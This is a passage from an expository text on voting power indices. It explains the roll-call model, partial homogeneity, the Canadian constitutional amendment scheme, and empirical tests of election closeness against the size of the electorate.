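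The roll-call model drops the assumption of unanimity. A clerk calls the voters in random order, each answers "yes" or "no", and the pivot may settle the outcome either way. According to Kurz and Napel, Mann and Shapley observed in 1960 that the index is the probability of being pivotal in this model if all voters say "yes" independently with the same probability, whatever that probability is. Mann and Shapley gave no proof, and Felsenthal and Machover gave the first explicit one in 1996.

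Fair coins show how it works. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], A's chance of being pivotal depends on when the clerk calls A.

- If A comes first, a "no" defeats the proposal and a "yes" leaves it open, so A is pivotal with probability 1/2.
- If A comes second, A settles the outcome either way when the first voter said "yes", but only by saying "no" when the first voter said "no". The probability is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.
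- If A comes third, the outcome is still open unless B and C have both said "no", so the probability is again 3/4.

A comes first in two of the six orders and later in the other four. The average is (2 × 1/2 + 4 × 3/4)/6 = 2/3, which is A's Shapley-Shubik index.

If the probability of a "yes" is p instead of 1/2, A's chances of being pivotal in first, second and third place are 1 − p, p + (1 − p)^2 and 1 − (1 − p)^2. When p is 0.9, these are 0.10, 0.91 and 0.99. The three chances add up to 2 for every p, so their average is always 2/3.

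The same thing happens to shareholder A in the five-voter rule.

| Votes | A called 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "yes" | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| All "no" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Fair coins | 0 | 5/16 | 9/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 0.45 |

The last entry for fair coins, 11/16, is A's Penrose-Banzhaf measure, because a voter called last is pivotal exactly when he or she is decisive. Kurz (2018) compares the two indices this way in *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions*. For the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, all the other voters have already announced their votes, while for the Shapley-Shubik index a voter may come anywhere in the order.

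### Why only the number of "yes" votes matters

Shapley showed in 1953 that only one way of assigning numbers to the players of a cooperative game satisfies a short list of conditions. Felsenthal and Machover proved their result indirectly, by checking that the roll-call model satisfies those conditions. They expected a direct proof to run into "rather formidable combinatorial difficulties". Bernardi and Freixas, in *The Shapley value analyzed under the Felsenthal and Machover bargaining model*, later gave a direct proof for votes decided by fair coins. They showed that of the 2^n × n! possible roll calls with n voters, 2^n × s!(n − s − 1)! make voter i pivotal on account of a given set S of s voters, which is the same share as in the original formula. *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (2016) extends the direct counting to votes that depend on one another.

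One can also see the result by rearranging the queue. As the clerk calls the voters, those who say "yes" fill a new line from the front, and those who say "no" fill it from the back. If A says "yes", then B "no" and then C "no", the new line is A, C, B. One voter in this line would be pivotal if everyone said "yes" in order from front to back. The proposal is certain to pass once the "yes" voters fill the line up to and including this voter, and certain to fail once the "no" voters fill it back to and including the same voter. The outcome is open until then, so this voter is also the pivot of the roll call. In the example under [3; 2, 1, 1], C is the pivot both in the new line and in the roll call.

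Suppose that votes are exchangeable, meaning that all sets of "yes" voters of the same size are equally likely. Every new line is then equally likely, and each voter is pivotal with the probability given by the index. This holds however likely the different sizes are, so it covers votes decided by fair coins, a common probability p of voting "yes" drawn from any distribution, and a chamber that always votes "yes". Kurz and Napel trace this more general result to combinatorial work by Hu in 2006.

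They add the converse, which completes the theorem: when the order of the calls is uniformly random and independent of the votes, each voter's probability of being pivotal equals the Shapley-Shubik index under every voting rule if and only if the votes are exchangeable.

When a proposal needs the approval of both of two voters, their chances of being pivotal in a roll call can differ from their Shapley-Shubik index, which is 1/2 each. If they vote alike, each is pivotal in one of the two equally likely orders. If only one votes "no", that voter is pivotal in either order. The two therefore have equal chances of being pivotal only if each is the lone opponent equally often. Suppose the first approves 90% of proposals and the second independently approves 50%. The first is then the lone opponent 5% of the time and the second 45%, so their chances of being pivotal are 0.30 and 0.70.

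For larger bodies, Kurz and Napel take any two voters i and j and any set X of other voters. They construct a game in which i and j have identical positions, but the difference between their pivot probabilities equals the probability that the "yes" voters are X and i minus the probability that they are X and j. The index gives voters in identical positions the same value, so these two sets of "yes" voters must be equally likely if the roll call is to reproduce the index. Exchanging one member at a time can turn any set of voters into any other of the same size, so all sets of the same size must be equally likely. The constructed game is a weighted sum of unanimity rules, each of which requires certain voters to all agree, so it is enough to assume that the roll call reproduces the index under those rules.

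The "only if" part applies to all rules taken together. Under a single rule, votes that are not exchangeable may still give the index. For instance, a dictator is pivotal in every roll call however anyone votes.

### The same votes under two events

For shareholder A in the five-voter rule, the two events give the following probabilities.

| Votes | Decisive in a single ballot | Pivotal in a roll call |
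|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | 0.688 | 0.45 |
| Common p, uniform | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Common p, density 2p | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Everyone always says "yes" | 0 | 0.45 |

If voters decide by tossing fair coins, the probability of being decisive in a single ballot is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, and the probability of being pivotal in a roll call is the Shapley-Shubik index. Someone who believes that voters are independent could therefore still use the Shapley-Shubik index if the question is who settles a roll call. The familiar advice to use the Penrose-Banzhaf measure for independent voters and the Shapley-Shubik index for voters with a common standard is incomplete because it assumes a single ballot. The probability reading of a single ballot depends heavily on the assumption that p is uniform, but that assumption makes no difference to the roll call.

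The drawback of this robustness is that whether an outcome is "open" in the roll-call model depends only on the voting rule, not on what anyone expects. In the last row of the table nobody doubts the result, yet A is still pivotal 45% of the time. Luce and Raiffa's complaint therefore still partly applies. The model does not have to assume that everyone says "yes", but the pivot may still be a voter whose "no" would have changed nothing.

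Kurz describes the pivot as the voter who removes the uncertainty about the outcome. In his example, three people vote by majority, [2; 1, 1, 1], and two vote "no" while one votes "yes". The pivot is whichever of the two "no" voters speaks later. In a single ballot, both would be decisive. A roll call always has one pivot, so the voters' probabilities of being pivotal add up to one in every vote and not just on average.

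### Do the indices count different things?

Das (2011), in *An Analysis of the Intrinsic Differences Between the Commonly Applied Voting Power*, argues that the difference between the indices goes deeper than the distribution of votes. He classifies measures by the kind of change they count. Banzhaf and Straffin count any voter who could change the result by switching, in either direction. Shapley and Shubik, in his view, count only a voter who currently says "no" and could turn defeat into success by saying "yes". From this he derives

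Shapley-Shubik index = P(i says "no") × [P(pass | i says "yes") − P(pass | i says "no")]

He considers the first factor a fundamental flaw. If voters can also abstain, or choose from a long list of degrees of approval, the probability of a plain "no" shrinks toward zero, and so does the index, even for a dictator. He compares the index's agreement with Straffin's measure in yes-or-no voting to a broken clock's agreement with a working one.

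Das is right that the original story has only one direction, but his formula does not give the index even in yes-or-no voting. In a majority vote of three with a common, uniform p, each voter is decisive with probability 1/3 and votes "no" in half of those cases, so the event he describes has probability 1/6, half of the index. No other distribution would make his formula give the index for all rules. With three voters, the probability would have to be 1/3 that nobody votes "yes", 1/6 for each voter that only that voter does, and 1/3 for each pair that only those two do. These probabilities add up to 11/6, which is more than 1.

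The objection about dictators does not apply to the roll call either. A dictator is always pivotal, because a dictator's vote settles the outcome however many options there are. Bernardi and Freixas note that the version with both "yes" and "no" votes has been extended to abstention and to several levels of approval, but they know of no such extension of the version in which everyone says "yes". This is a practical reason to prefer the roll-call model, and a better reply to Das than defending the original story.

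In *I-Power and P-Power*, Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz take the opposite position to Das, arguing that both indices are probabilities of being in a "decisive position" and that neither needs cooperative game theory. Like Shapley and Shubik, they read an ordering as a ranking of members by strength of support. If a member votes "yes", so does everyone ranked higher, and if a member votes "no", so does everyone ranked lower. The pivot's vote therefore always agrees with the outcome.

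A voter can agree with the outcome without being decisive, as the pivot can when everyone says "yes". But suppose that everyone ahead of a voter in the ranking says "yes" and everyone behind says "no". The voter is then decisive in that ballot exactly when he or she is pivotal in the ordering. If all rankings are equally likely, the index is therefore the probability that a voter is decisive when opinion divides at that voter. Pivots reduce to decisiveness only in such ballots, and in an ordinary ballot opinion may divide anywhere.

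Turnovec and colleagues also see a practical advantage in using pivots. Suppose that the largest member of [9; 6, 4, 1, 1, 1] permanently leaves one of its six votes unused while the quota stays at nine. Its chance of being decisive when the others vote by fair coin toss falls from 9/16 to 8/16, but its normalised share rises from 9/19 to 8/16, much as Ireland's rose in 1986. The Shapley-Shubik index, which needs no normalising, falls from 0.55 to 0.50. *New Measure of Voting Power* (Turnovec, 2007) proposes a general measure that includes both indices as special cases.

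### Influence and news

The bracket in Das's formula is widely used as a measure of power in its own right:

P(pass | i says "yes") − P(pass | i says "no")

In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman (2003) defines a voter's power by this difference and describes it as the probability that changing the vote changes the outcome. The two are equal in his model, where each voter decides by an independent coin toss. In a majority vote among nine people, for example, both are 0.273. Das claims they are equal under any probability model, but his derivation assumes that the other voters behave the same way however voter i votes.

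The identity fails when votes are correlated. For example, in a majority vote among three voters under the homogeneity assumption, if i votes "yes", the other two both vote "yes" with probability 1/2, split with probability 1/3 and both vote "no" with probability 1/6. If i votes "no", the first and last probabilities swap.

P(pass | i says "yes") = 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6

P(pass | i says "no") = 1/6

The difference is 2/3, but i is decisive only when the others split, which has probability 1/3. The rest comes from what i's vote reveals about the other two. Their chance of passing the proposal without i is 1/2 after i's "yes" and 1/6 after i's "no", a gap of 1/3. The general formula has the same two parts:

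difference = P(i is decisive | i says "yes") + [P(others pass it without i | i says "yes") − P(others pass it without i | i says "no")]

The first part is influence, and the second is the information that one person's vote gives about the others. The second part is zero when votes are independent, but under a common standard it soon dominates as the number of voters grows. For a majority vote among an odd number n of people under that standard, the total difference is (n + 1)/(2n), while the probability of being decisive is 1/n. In an assembly of 101 members, these values are 0.505 and 0.0099.

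A dummy can have a positive difference. If A decides alone and B has no say, but both judge proposals by a common standard with uniform p, A says "yes" with probability 2/3 when B does and 1/3 when B does not, so the difference for B is 1/3. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* calls the difference a voter's "effect" to distinguish it from influence, and gives the example of someone who always votes for the candidate leading in the polls. This voter's effect can be large even though the candidate would have won anyway.

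*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) proposes the difference as a measure of how much it helps to know a voter's choice in advance. Koster and colleagues use an example by Moshé Machover to argue that decisiveness can miss something. Five people vote by majority, but a split of three to two never occurs, and the other twelve divisions are equally likely. Nobody is ever decisive, so each voter's probability of decisiveness is zero, which Koster and colleagues find counterintuitive. The difference is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 for each voter. These votes are exchangeable, so each voter is also pivotal in a roll call with probability 1/5. The three numbers measure different things. Zero is the right answer for a member who wonders whether switching would ever have changed a result, but it would mislead a journalist who wants to know whose vote is worth finding out beforehand.

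The questions can have very different answers, as the Dutch Parliament of 2008 to 2010 shows. Koster and colleagues used 2,720 recorded votes to estimate how often its eleven parties split in each possible way. The Socialist Party (SP), with 25 seats, and the Verdonk party, with one, voted the same way every time, so both have a difference of 0.217. Yet when they voted "yes", the SP was decisive 23.5% of the time and Verdonk 0.1%. GreenLeft (GL), with seven seats and outside the government, had the second-highest difference at 0.468, although its Shapley-Shubik index was only 0.044. GL's support was good evidence that a bill would pass, even if the bill did not need GL's votes.

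Koster and colleagues prove that, with three or more voters, no distribution of votes makes the Shapley-Shubik index equal the difference P(pass | "yes") − P(pass | "no") for all games. Averages of a voter's contributions equal this difference only when votes are independent. All voters would then need to have the same fixed probability p of voting "yes", which is incompatible with the index's weights. Estimating the difference from voting records therefore does not give a Shapley-Shubik probability.

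### Matching the event to the body

If members vote at the same time, by ballot paper or by pressing buttons, the votes have no order, so no single vote can be identified as the one that settled the outcome. The natural question is whether a member could have changed the result by voting differently. The index is the probability of this only under a suitable distribution of votes, such as when each member independently votes yes with the same probability p, and p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Secrecy matters little here, since a simultaneous show of hands is open and still has no first or last voter. The single ballot is also the better model for a roll call in which members may change their answers until the chair declares the result.

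Being pivotal in a roll call seems the natural event for a sequential, open vote, but the index applies only if the calling order is random. Suppose the rule is [3; 2, 1, 1] and each member votes by tossing a fair coin. If the calling order is always A, B, C, their chances of being pivotal are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it is always B, C, A, the chances are 3/4 for A, 0 for B and 1/4 for C. Neither result matches the index, which is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A body with a fixed calling order therefore needs its own calculation, unless the aim is to value the seats before anyone knows the order.

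Members who hear earlier answers may also follow them. Suppose the first voter under [3; 2, 1, 1] tosses a fair coin and the other two copy the result. The votes are exchangeable and independent of the order, so A is pivotal with probability 2/3, as the theorem implies. But the first voter determines the outcome, and each member votes first with probability 1/3. When members follow each other, the pivotal member, who completes the majority, may not be the one whose vote led the others to join it.

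The order can also come from gathering support before a vote. A sponsor who collects promises one by one, starting with the keenest members, reaches a point where one more promise is enough. The member who can give that promise is the pivot and has a strong position, even if everybody later votes at the same time. Using the index this way requires every order of approach to be equally likely, which is a claim about the members' enthusiasm, not the voting procedure.

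## Deciding which voters share a standard

Even when all members vote at the same time, the choice of index depends on how strongly their opinions are correlated. Straffin (1994), in *Power and stability in politics*, recommends the Shapley-Shubik index if the voters judge proposals by a common standard and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure if they judge independently. If only some of them share a standard, Straffin divides the voters into groups and calculates each voter's chance of being decisive from the grouping.

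### What to look for in a body

A shared mandate is a good reason to assume a common standard. Members of a grants committee who apply the same published criteria will mostly agree on very strong and very weak applications, and when they disagree, who takes which side will be hard to predict. If the same members repeatedly oppose each other, the assumption is wrong despite their shared mandate.

The independence assumption suits members whose reasons for voting are unrelated. It would fit governments that consider only a proposal's effects on their own territory if those effects varied unpredictably from place to place, but not if a recession made the same proposals attractive to all of them.

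Party, region and economic interest are the usual grounds for grouping voters, but their jobs can matter as much. *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* (Braham and Steffen 2002) describes a bank in which a large, risky loan needs the consent of both the staff who expand credit and the staff who manage risk. The bank rewards each department for pursuing its own aim, so an outsider can predict the grouping without knowing the staff.

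Sometimes the groups are written into the voting rule. HKUST's notes describe a council with five members from a majority community and two from a minority, where a bill needs four votes, including at least one from the minority. A minority member is decisive with probability 0.21 if all seven members share a standard, and 0.33 if each community has its own. Requiring a minority vote matters more when the communities judge bills differently, which is presumably when the minority wants that protection.

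Voters who share a standard can still vote against each other, so a party that always votes as one should instead be treated as a single voter with its members' combined weight. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], A is decisive with probability 2/3 if B and C only share a standard. If B and C always vote as one, the rule becomes [3; 2, 2] and the probability falls to 1/2.

Under the homogeneity assumption, no two members can be closer allies than any other two. Steffen (2002), in *Essays in the Theory of Voting Power*, compares such voters to clones, which is too strong for people who disagree on a third of proposals. The independence assumption sets every correlation to zero, so it leaves out anything that makes a proposal popular in general. Grouping allows a correlation of 1/3 within groups and zero between them, so it cannot represent a party whose members agree 95% of the time, or two parties that habitually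 oppose each other.

### A separate p for each group

Straffin's name for the grouped model is partial homogeneity. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the voters into groups that do not overlap. A group can consist of one voter.
2. Give each group its own acceptance probability, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the other groups' probabilities.
3. For each voter, write down the probability that the others' votes make that voter decisive, using the group's p for every "yes" and 1 − p for every "no".
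4. Integrate the result over each p from 0 to 1.

Suppose that A and B share a standard under [3; 2, 1, 1] and C judges separately. Write p for the acceptance probability of A and B, and r for C's. A is decisive unless B and C both say "no", B is decisive if A says "yes" and C says "no", and C is decisive if A says "yes" and B says "no":

f_A = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r), which averages 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

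f_B = p(1 − r), which averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

f_C = p(1 − p), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

In the Polish paper *Struktura cząstkowej jednolitości graczy a ich znaczenie w zgromadzeniu*, Bożykowski and Jasiński (2014) do the same calculation for every grouping of these three voters. The table omits the case in which A and C share a standard, because that case only swaps the values of B and C in the third row.

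| Grouping | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| A apart from B and C | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/6 |
| A and B apart from C | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/6 |
| All apart | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

B and C have one vote each and the same position under the rule, but B is decisive more often in the third row. C is decisive only when A and B disagree, and B only when A and C disagree. A and B disagree less often because they share a standard, while A and C have independent standards.

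When A and B share a standard, C's chance of being decisive is 1/6, down from 1/4 when all three voters are independent, while B's stays at 1/4. It is therefore more accurate to say that C has lost than to say, as Bożykowski and Jasiński do, that B has gained from its similarity to A. In general, a voter's chance of being decisive depends only on how the *other* voters' opinions are related. A's value in the table is 2/3 whenever B and C share a standard and 3/4 whenever they do not, whichever group A belongs to.

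Larger groups don't require integrals, because every number of "yes" votes within a group is equally likely. Suppose that the three small shareholders in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] share a standard, while A and B each judge alone. The number of small shareholders in favour is then 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/4 each. B is decisive if A says "yes" and at most one small shareholder does, or if A says "no" and all three small shareholders say "yes". B's probability of being decisive is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. By the same method, A's probability is 5/8 and each small shareholder's is 1/6.

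B's value of 0.375 is higher than both its Shapley-Shubik index (0.20) and its Penrose-Banzhaf measure (0.31). Bożykowski and Jasiński divide the values that result from grouping by their sum and call them hybrid indices. The hybrid index is the Shapley-Shubik index when all voters form one group and the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf measure when every voter is alone. These are the extremes of grouping, but the right answer need not lie between the two indices.

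### The Canadian amendment scheme

Straffin applied the method to a scheme for amending the Canadian constitution, proposed at a 1971 conference in Victoria. An amendment needed the consent of Ontario, Quebec and at least two of the four Atlantic provinces (New Brunswick, Nova Scotia, Prince Edward Island and Newfoundland). In the west, it needed either British Columbia and at least one of the three prairie provinces (Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba), or all three prairie provinces. Leaving out Ontario and Quebec gives the eight-member rule under which, as Napel notes, the two measures rank seats differently.

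HKUST's notes analyze the case under four assumptions about the provinces. Some of their results are shares of a total, which the table converts back into probabilities of being decisive. In the column for regional groups, the Atlantic provinces share one standard, the prairie provinces share another, and Ontario, Quebec and British Columbia each have their own.

| Province | Share of population | One common standard | Regional groups | Only Quebec apart | All independent |
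|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 34.9% | 0.315 | 0.150 | 0.211 | 0.172 |
| Quebec | 28.9% | 0.315 | 0.150 | 0.315 | 0.172 |
| British Columbia | 9.4% | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.129 |
| Each prairie province | 4.8% to 7.3% | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Each Atlantic province | 0.5% to 3.8% | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Sum over all ten | 100% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The first column of probabilities is the Shapley-Shubik index. The 1973 article *A Shapley Value Analysis of the Proposed Canadian Constitutional Amendment Scheme* had already taken this approach. HKUST's notes quote the verdict that the result "matches the distribution of population surprisingly well". Under the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf measure, Ontario and Quebec have only 22% each, and the notes conclude that the scheme would seriously under-represent them.

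The regional grouping seems more realistic than either extreme. According to HKUST's notes, Quebec and British Columbia are likely to act independently, while the Atlantic provinces are likely to share a standard. Under this grouping, Ontario and Quebec each have 23% of the total power, and the Atlantic provinces together have 19%, with 10% of the population. The favourable assessment of the scheme therefore depends on assuming that all ten provinces, including Quebec, judge amendments alike.

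The grouping also determines whether a prairie province or an Atlantic province is decisive more often. An Atlantic province can be decisive only if exactly one of the other three says "yes", which has probability 3/8 if they toss coins and 1/4 if they share a standard. A prairie province can be decisive only if the other two vote alike and British Columbia votes the opposite way, which has probability 1/4 with coins and 1/3 if the two share a standard. A shared standard within each region therefore raises the prairie provinces' chance of being decisive and lowers that of the Atlantic provinces, enough to reverse their order.

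A voter's share of the total can rise even when its chance of being decisive does not. When Quebec judges alone and the other nine provinces share a standard, Quebec's share rises from 32% to 39%, which HKUST's notes present as considerable power due to its veto. But its chance of being decisive is still 0.315, because the other nine still share a standard with each other. Its share rises because the other provinces' combined chance falls. They now need the consent of a province whose opinion they cannot predict from their own, which reduces Ontario's chance by a third.

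The notes also suggest that a province with a veto gains power as the other provinces become more alike. This is true of Quebec's share in all four columns but not of its probability, which is lower with regional groups (0.150) than with complete independence (0.172).

Ten provinces can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and an analyst free to choose among them can produce very different results. Bożykowski and Jasiński find Straffin's choice sensible but object that it rested on his reading of the political debate, which others can only compare with their own impressions. They prefer to estimate the grouping from recorded votes.

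### When a heavier voter is decisive less often

With grouping, a voter may be decisive less often than someone with fewer votes. For example, [30; 20, 10, 11] has the same winning sets as the three-voter example [3; 2, 1, 1]. If A and B share a standard, B is decisive with probability 1/4, while C, who has one more vote than B, is decisive with probability 1/6.

In the seventh-term Polish parliament, for example, the largest party, Civic Platform (PO), had 207 seats and governed with the Polish People's Party (PSL), which had 28. PO could form a majority with any one of four other parties, and those four could also win together without PO. PSL therefore had the same position under the voting rule as the main opposition party, Law and Justice (PiS), which had 136 seats. Bożykowski and Jasiński put the two governing parties in one group and the three opposition parties in another. PSL is then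 decisive with probability 1/4 and PiS with probability 1/9, because the opposition parties tend to agree, so PO often faces all three at once and needs PSL.

In these examples the extra votes are useless, because both voters turn the same sets into winning ones. Braham and Steffen give a harder case, the rule [51; 30, 26, 16, 12, 9, 7], in which the heavier voter can do more. The voter with 30 votes turns 18 sets from losing to winning, and the voter with 26 turns only 14. The voter with 30 votes judges alone. The voters with 26, 16 and 12 votes share a standard and accept with probability t, while the two smallest voters have the opposite standard and accept with probability 1 − t.

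| Votes | 30 | 26 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being decisive | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The voters with 26, 16 and 12 votes have 54 in total, enough to pass a proposal. They are the only supporters of one proposal in twelve, which would fail without the voter with 26 votes and passes whether or not the voter with 30 supports it. Each winning set that needs the voter with 30 votes has a probability of at most one in sixty. The opposed standards depart from Straffin's independent groups, but the result also holds if the two groups' probabilities are independent, with values of 0.36 for the voter with 30 votes and 0.47 for the voter with 26.

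This violates local monotonicity, which requires that a voter with at least as many votes as another never has less power. Felsenthal and Machover think the case for the underlying principle is "so strong that it hardly needs spelling out", and would reject any measure of a priori power that breaks it. Braham and Steffen reply that votes are only part of a voter's resources. A voter's position in an organisation and number of like-minded colleagues also count, much as knowledge of the terrain can help badly armed guerrillas defeat a well-equipped army. They expect power to increase with these wider resources, but offer no way to measure them, so their claim is hard to test.

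A more precise defence lets the two voters exchange seats but keep their opinions. In Braham and Steffen's example, the independent voter's chance of being decisive then falls from 0.40 to 0.33 and the other's rises from 0.47 to 0.53, so both would rather have the 30 votes. The same holds under any weighted rule and for any pattern of opinions, because whenever a person would be decisive in the lighter of two seats, they would also be decisive in the heavier one after an exchange.

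The violation is therefore no reason to reject partial homogeneity as a way of calculating probabilities. The voter with 26 votes is decisive more often because the other voters' opinions are related in a way that favours that voter, and a method that ignored this would get the probability wrong. But the calculation does not show that 26 votes are worth more than 30, so it is not a basis for ranking the seats. Whether a grouping can ever be part of an a priori assessment is a separate dispute.

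Alliances can have the same effect without a probability model of shared standards. *Statistical Analysis of the Regional Veto Formula* (Heard and Swartz, 1997) examines a later Canadian rule under which Prince Edward Island, the smallest province, cannot affect whether the Atlantic region consents. If Nova Scotia and New Brunswick commit to supporting Prince Edward Island, its power to prevent a regional majority rises from zero to 0.5, while that of Newfoundland, which has more than four times as many people, falls from 0.5 to zero.

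Having allies is not always an advantage, however. Braham and Steffen also consider five voters with one vote each who decide by majority. If four share a standard and the fifth has an independent one, the four are each decisive with probability 0.25 and the fifth with 0.20. If the four form two pairs with opposite standards, the fifth is decisive with probability 0.53 and the others with 0.42, since the pairs' votes often cancel out. The fifth voter's advantage comes entirely from this opposition, because all five would be decisive with probability 1/3 if the two pairs had independent standards.

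### Placing voters by ideology

Under grouping, two voters either share a standard or have nothing in common. Shenoy (1982), in *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games*, allows degrees of affinity by placing voters at points in a ball of radius 1/2. The dimensions of the ball represent political questions such as economic policy, and each proposal is a direction in this space. A voter's acceptance probability p is 1/2 plus the voter's position along that direction, measured from the centre and negative on the opposite side. Voters at the centre always have p = 1/2, so if everyone is there, the model gives the Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

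Voters at a common point on the edge have the same p, which varies from 0 to 1 with the direction of the proposal. The model gives the Shapley-Shubik index if p is uniformly distributed. With two political dimensions and all directions equally likely, values of p near 0 and 1 are too common, and A's chance of being decisive under [3; 2, 1, 1] is 5/8 instead of 2/3. Shenoy proves that the model gives the index if a proposal at angle θ to the voters' position has density |sin θ|/4, which makes proposals the voters strongly like or dislike rarer. With three dimensions, equally likely directions are enough, because the height of a random point on a sphere is uniformly distributed, and so p is too.

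## Checking the assumption against real votes

Grouping voters or placing them by ideology implies a claim about how they vote, and voting records can show that claim to be wrong. Election results mainly test one part of the homogeneity assumption, that voters share a standard. A committee's minutes can also be used to test whether p is uniform, if one knows how proposals got onto its agenda.

### One voter among many

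Suppose an odd number n of people, with one vote each, decide by simple majority. A voter is decisive if the other n − 1 split evenly. Under the homogeneity assumption, the others are equally likely to cast any number of "yes" votes from 0 to n − 1, so the probability of an even split is 1/n. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) shows that the probability of being decisive is also 1/n for an even number of voters if a fair lottery breaks ties.

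If the others toss fair coins instead, write 2k for their number. The probability of an even split is then

(2k)!/(k! × k!) × 1/2^(2k)

Stirling's approximation, m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)^m, reduces this to 1/√(πk), or about √(2/(πn)).

| Voters | Common standard, uniform p | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.246 |
| 101 | 0.0099 | 0.080 |
| 10,001 | 0.0001 | 0.0080 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.000001 | 0.0008 |

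When the electorate grows a hundredfold, a voter's chance of being decisive falls by a factor of a hundred under the homogeneity assumption, but only by a factor of ten if voters toss coins, because coin tosses make large votes extremely close. With a million voters, the "yes" share would lie between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time. We can therefore test the coin model by checking whether large elections are much closer than small ones.

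### Closeness and the size of the electorate

Penrose himself found that people do not vote as if tossing coins. If D is the difference between the two sides' votes and N is the number of voters, D²/N averages one under coin tossing. According to Le Breton and colleagues, Penrose calculated this ratio for 26 US presidential elections, found an average far above one, and inferred that people vote in blocs. The homogeneity assumption makes the expected ratio too high, since with uniform p the average would be (N + 2)/3. For an election with 70 million voters and a margin of five percentage points, the ratio is 175,000, compared with an average of one under coin tossing and about 23 million under uniform p.

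Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin model on a much larger set of elections:

- US presidential elections, state by state, from 1960 to 2000
- elections to the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992 and to the US Senate from 1988 to 1996
- elections to both chambers of US state legislatures from 1984 to 1990
- European national elections from 1950 to 1998

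Gelman and colleagues measured how far the vote share was from one half in each contest and fitted curves of the form c × n^a to these distances, where n is the number of voters. (In the data other than the presidential votes, they left out contests in which the loser got less than 10%.) The exponent a would be −0.5 if everyone voted by flipping a fair coin, and zero if the size of the electorate made no difference. The best fit for the presidential votes was −0.16. In all the other data sets the exponent was also closer to zero than to −0.5, and they estimated that it was generally about −0.1. With that exponent, the distance is about 37% smaller in an electorate a hundred times larger, whereas with coin flips it would be 90% smaller.

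In a large electorate of n voters, the chance of being decisive is roughly the probability density of the vote share at one half, divided by n. If margins shrink as n^−0.1, the density near one half grows as n^0.1, and the chance of being decisive falls as n^−0.9. This is much closer to 1/n than to the 1/√n implied by the coin model, so Gelman and colleagues reject that model.

Their step from margins to ties assumes that nothing unusual happens very close to 50%. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter counted actual one-vote margins and also report that their frequency falls in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate over a wide range. In the smallest US elections, however, one-vote margins became more frequent as the electorate grew.

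Gelman and colleagues also ran a simulation to find out why the coin model fails. They took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, shifted each year's results so that the national vote was tied, and assigned the districts to states at random. This removed national, regional and state-wide swings but kept the differences between districts. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the coin model predicts. The model therefore fails because events such as a recession or a scandal move many voters in the same direction, and adding voters does not average these shifts out.

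Despite its title, the article does not test the Shapley-Shubik index. Gelman and colleagues leave it out because they see it as a measure of a legislator's share of the spoils. Their evidence counts against the Penrose-Banzhaf measure as a description of elections.

### Why a 1/n decline does not confirm uniform p

The homogeneity assumption predicts the right rate of decline, but so do many others. Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981), in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*, showed that if all voters share a random p with density f, the chance of being decisive in a large electorate is approximately f(1/2)/n. I. J. Good and L. S. Mayer had already derived this kind of result in 1975, as Myatt (2012) points out in *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout*.

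The result holds because, for a given p, the vote share stays very close to p. With a million voters, its standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points. A tie is therefore realistic only if p is within about a tenth of a percentage point of one half, and the density of p outside that range hardly matters.

| Common p, a million voters | Chance of being decisive |
|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
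| Uniform between 0.45 and 0.55 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Uniform between 0.51 and 0.61 | less than 1 in 10^90 |
| Always 1/2 | about 1 in 1,250 |

The second and third rows have the same spread and differ only in location. When p is uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, its density at one half is 10, so the chance of a tie is 10/n. When p is uniform between 0.51 and 0.61, its density at one half is zero, and a tie is extremely unlikely.

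Gelman and colleagues' finding is therefore evidence that voters share a source of uncertainty whose spread hardly depends on the size of the electorate. It does not show that p is uniform, and actual election margins suggest that it is not. If p were uniform, the average squared margin would be 1/3, which corresponds to a typical margin of 58 percentage points. Even Lyndon Johnson won his 1964 landslide by only about 23 points. Mulligan and Hunter also found that closer margins are generally more frequent than wider ones in state legislature elections, whereas uniform p would make all margins equally frequent.

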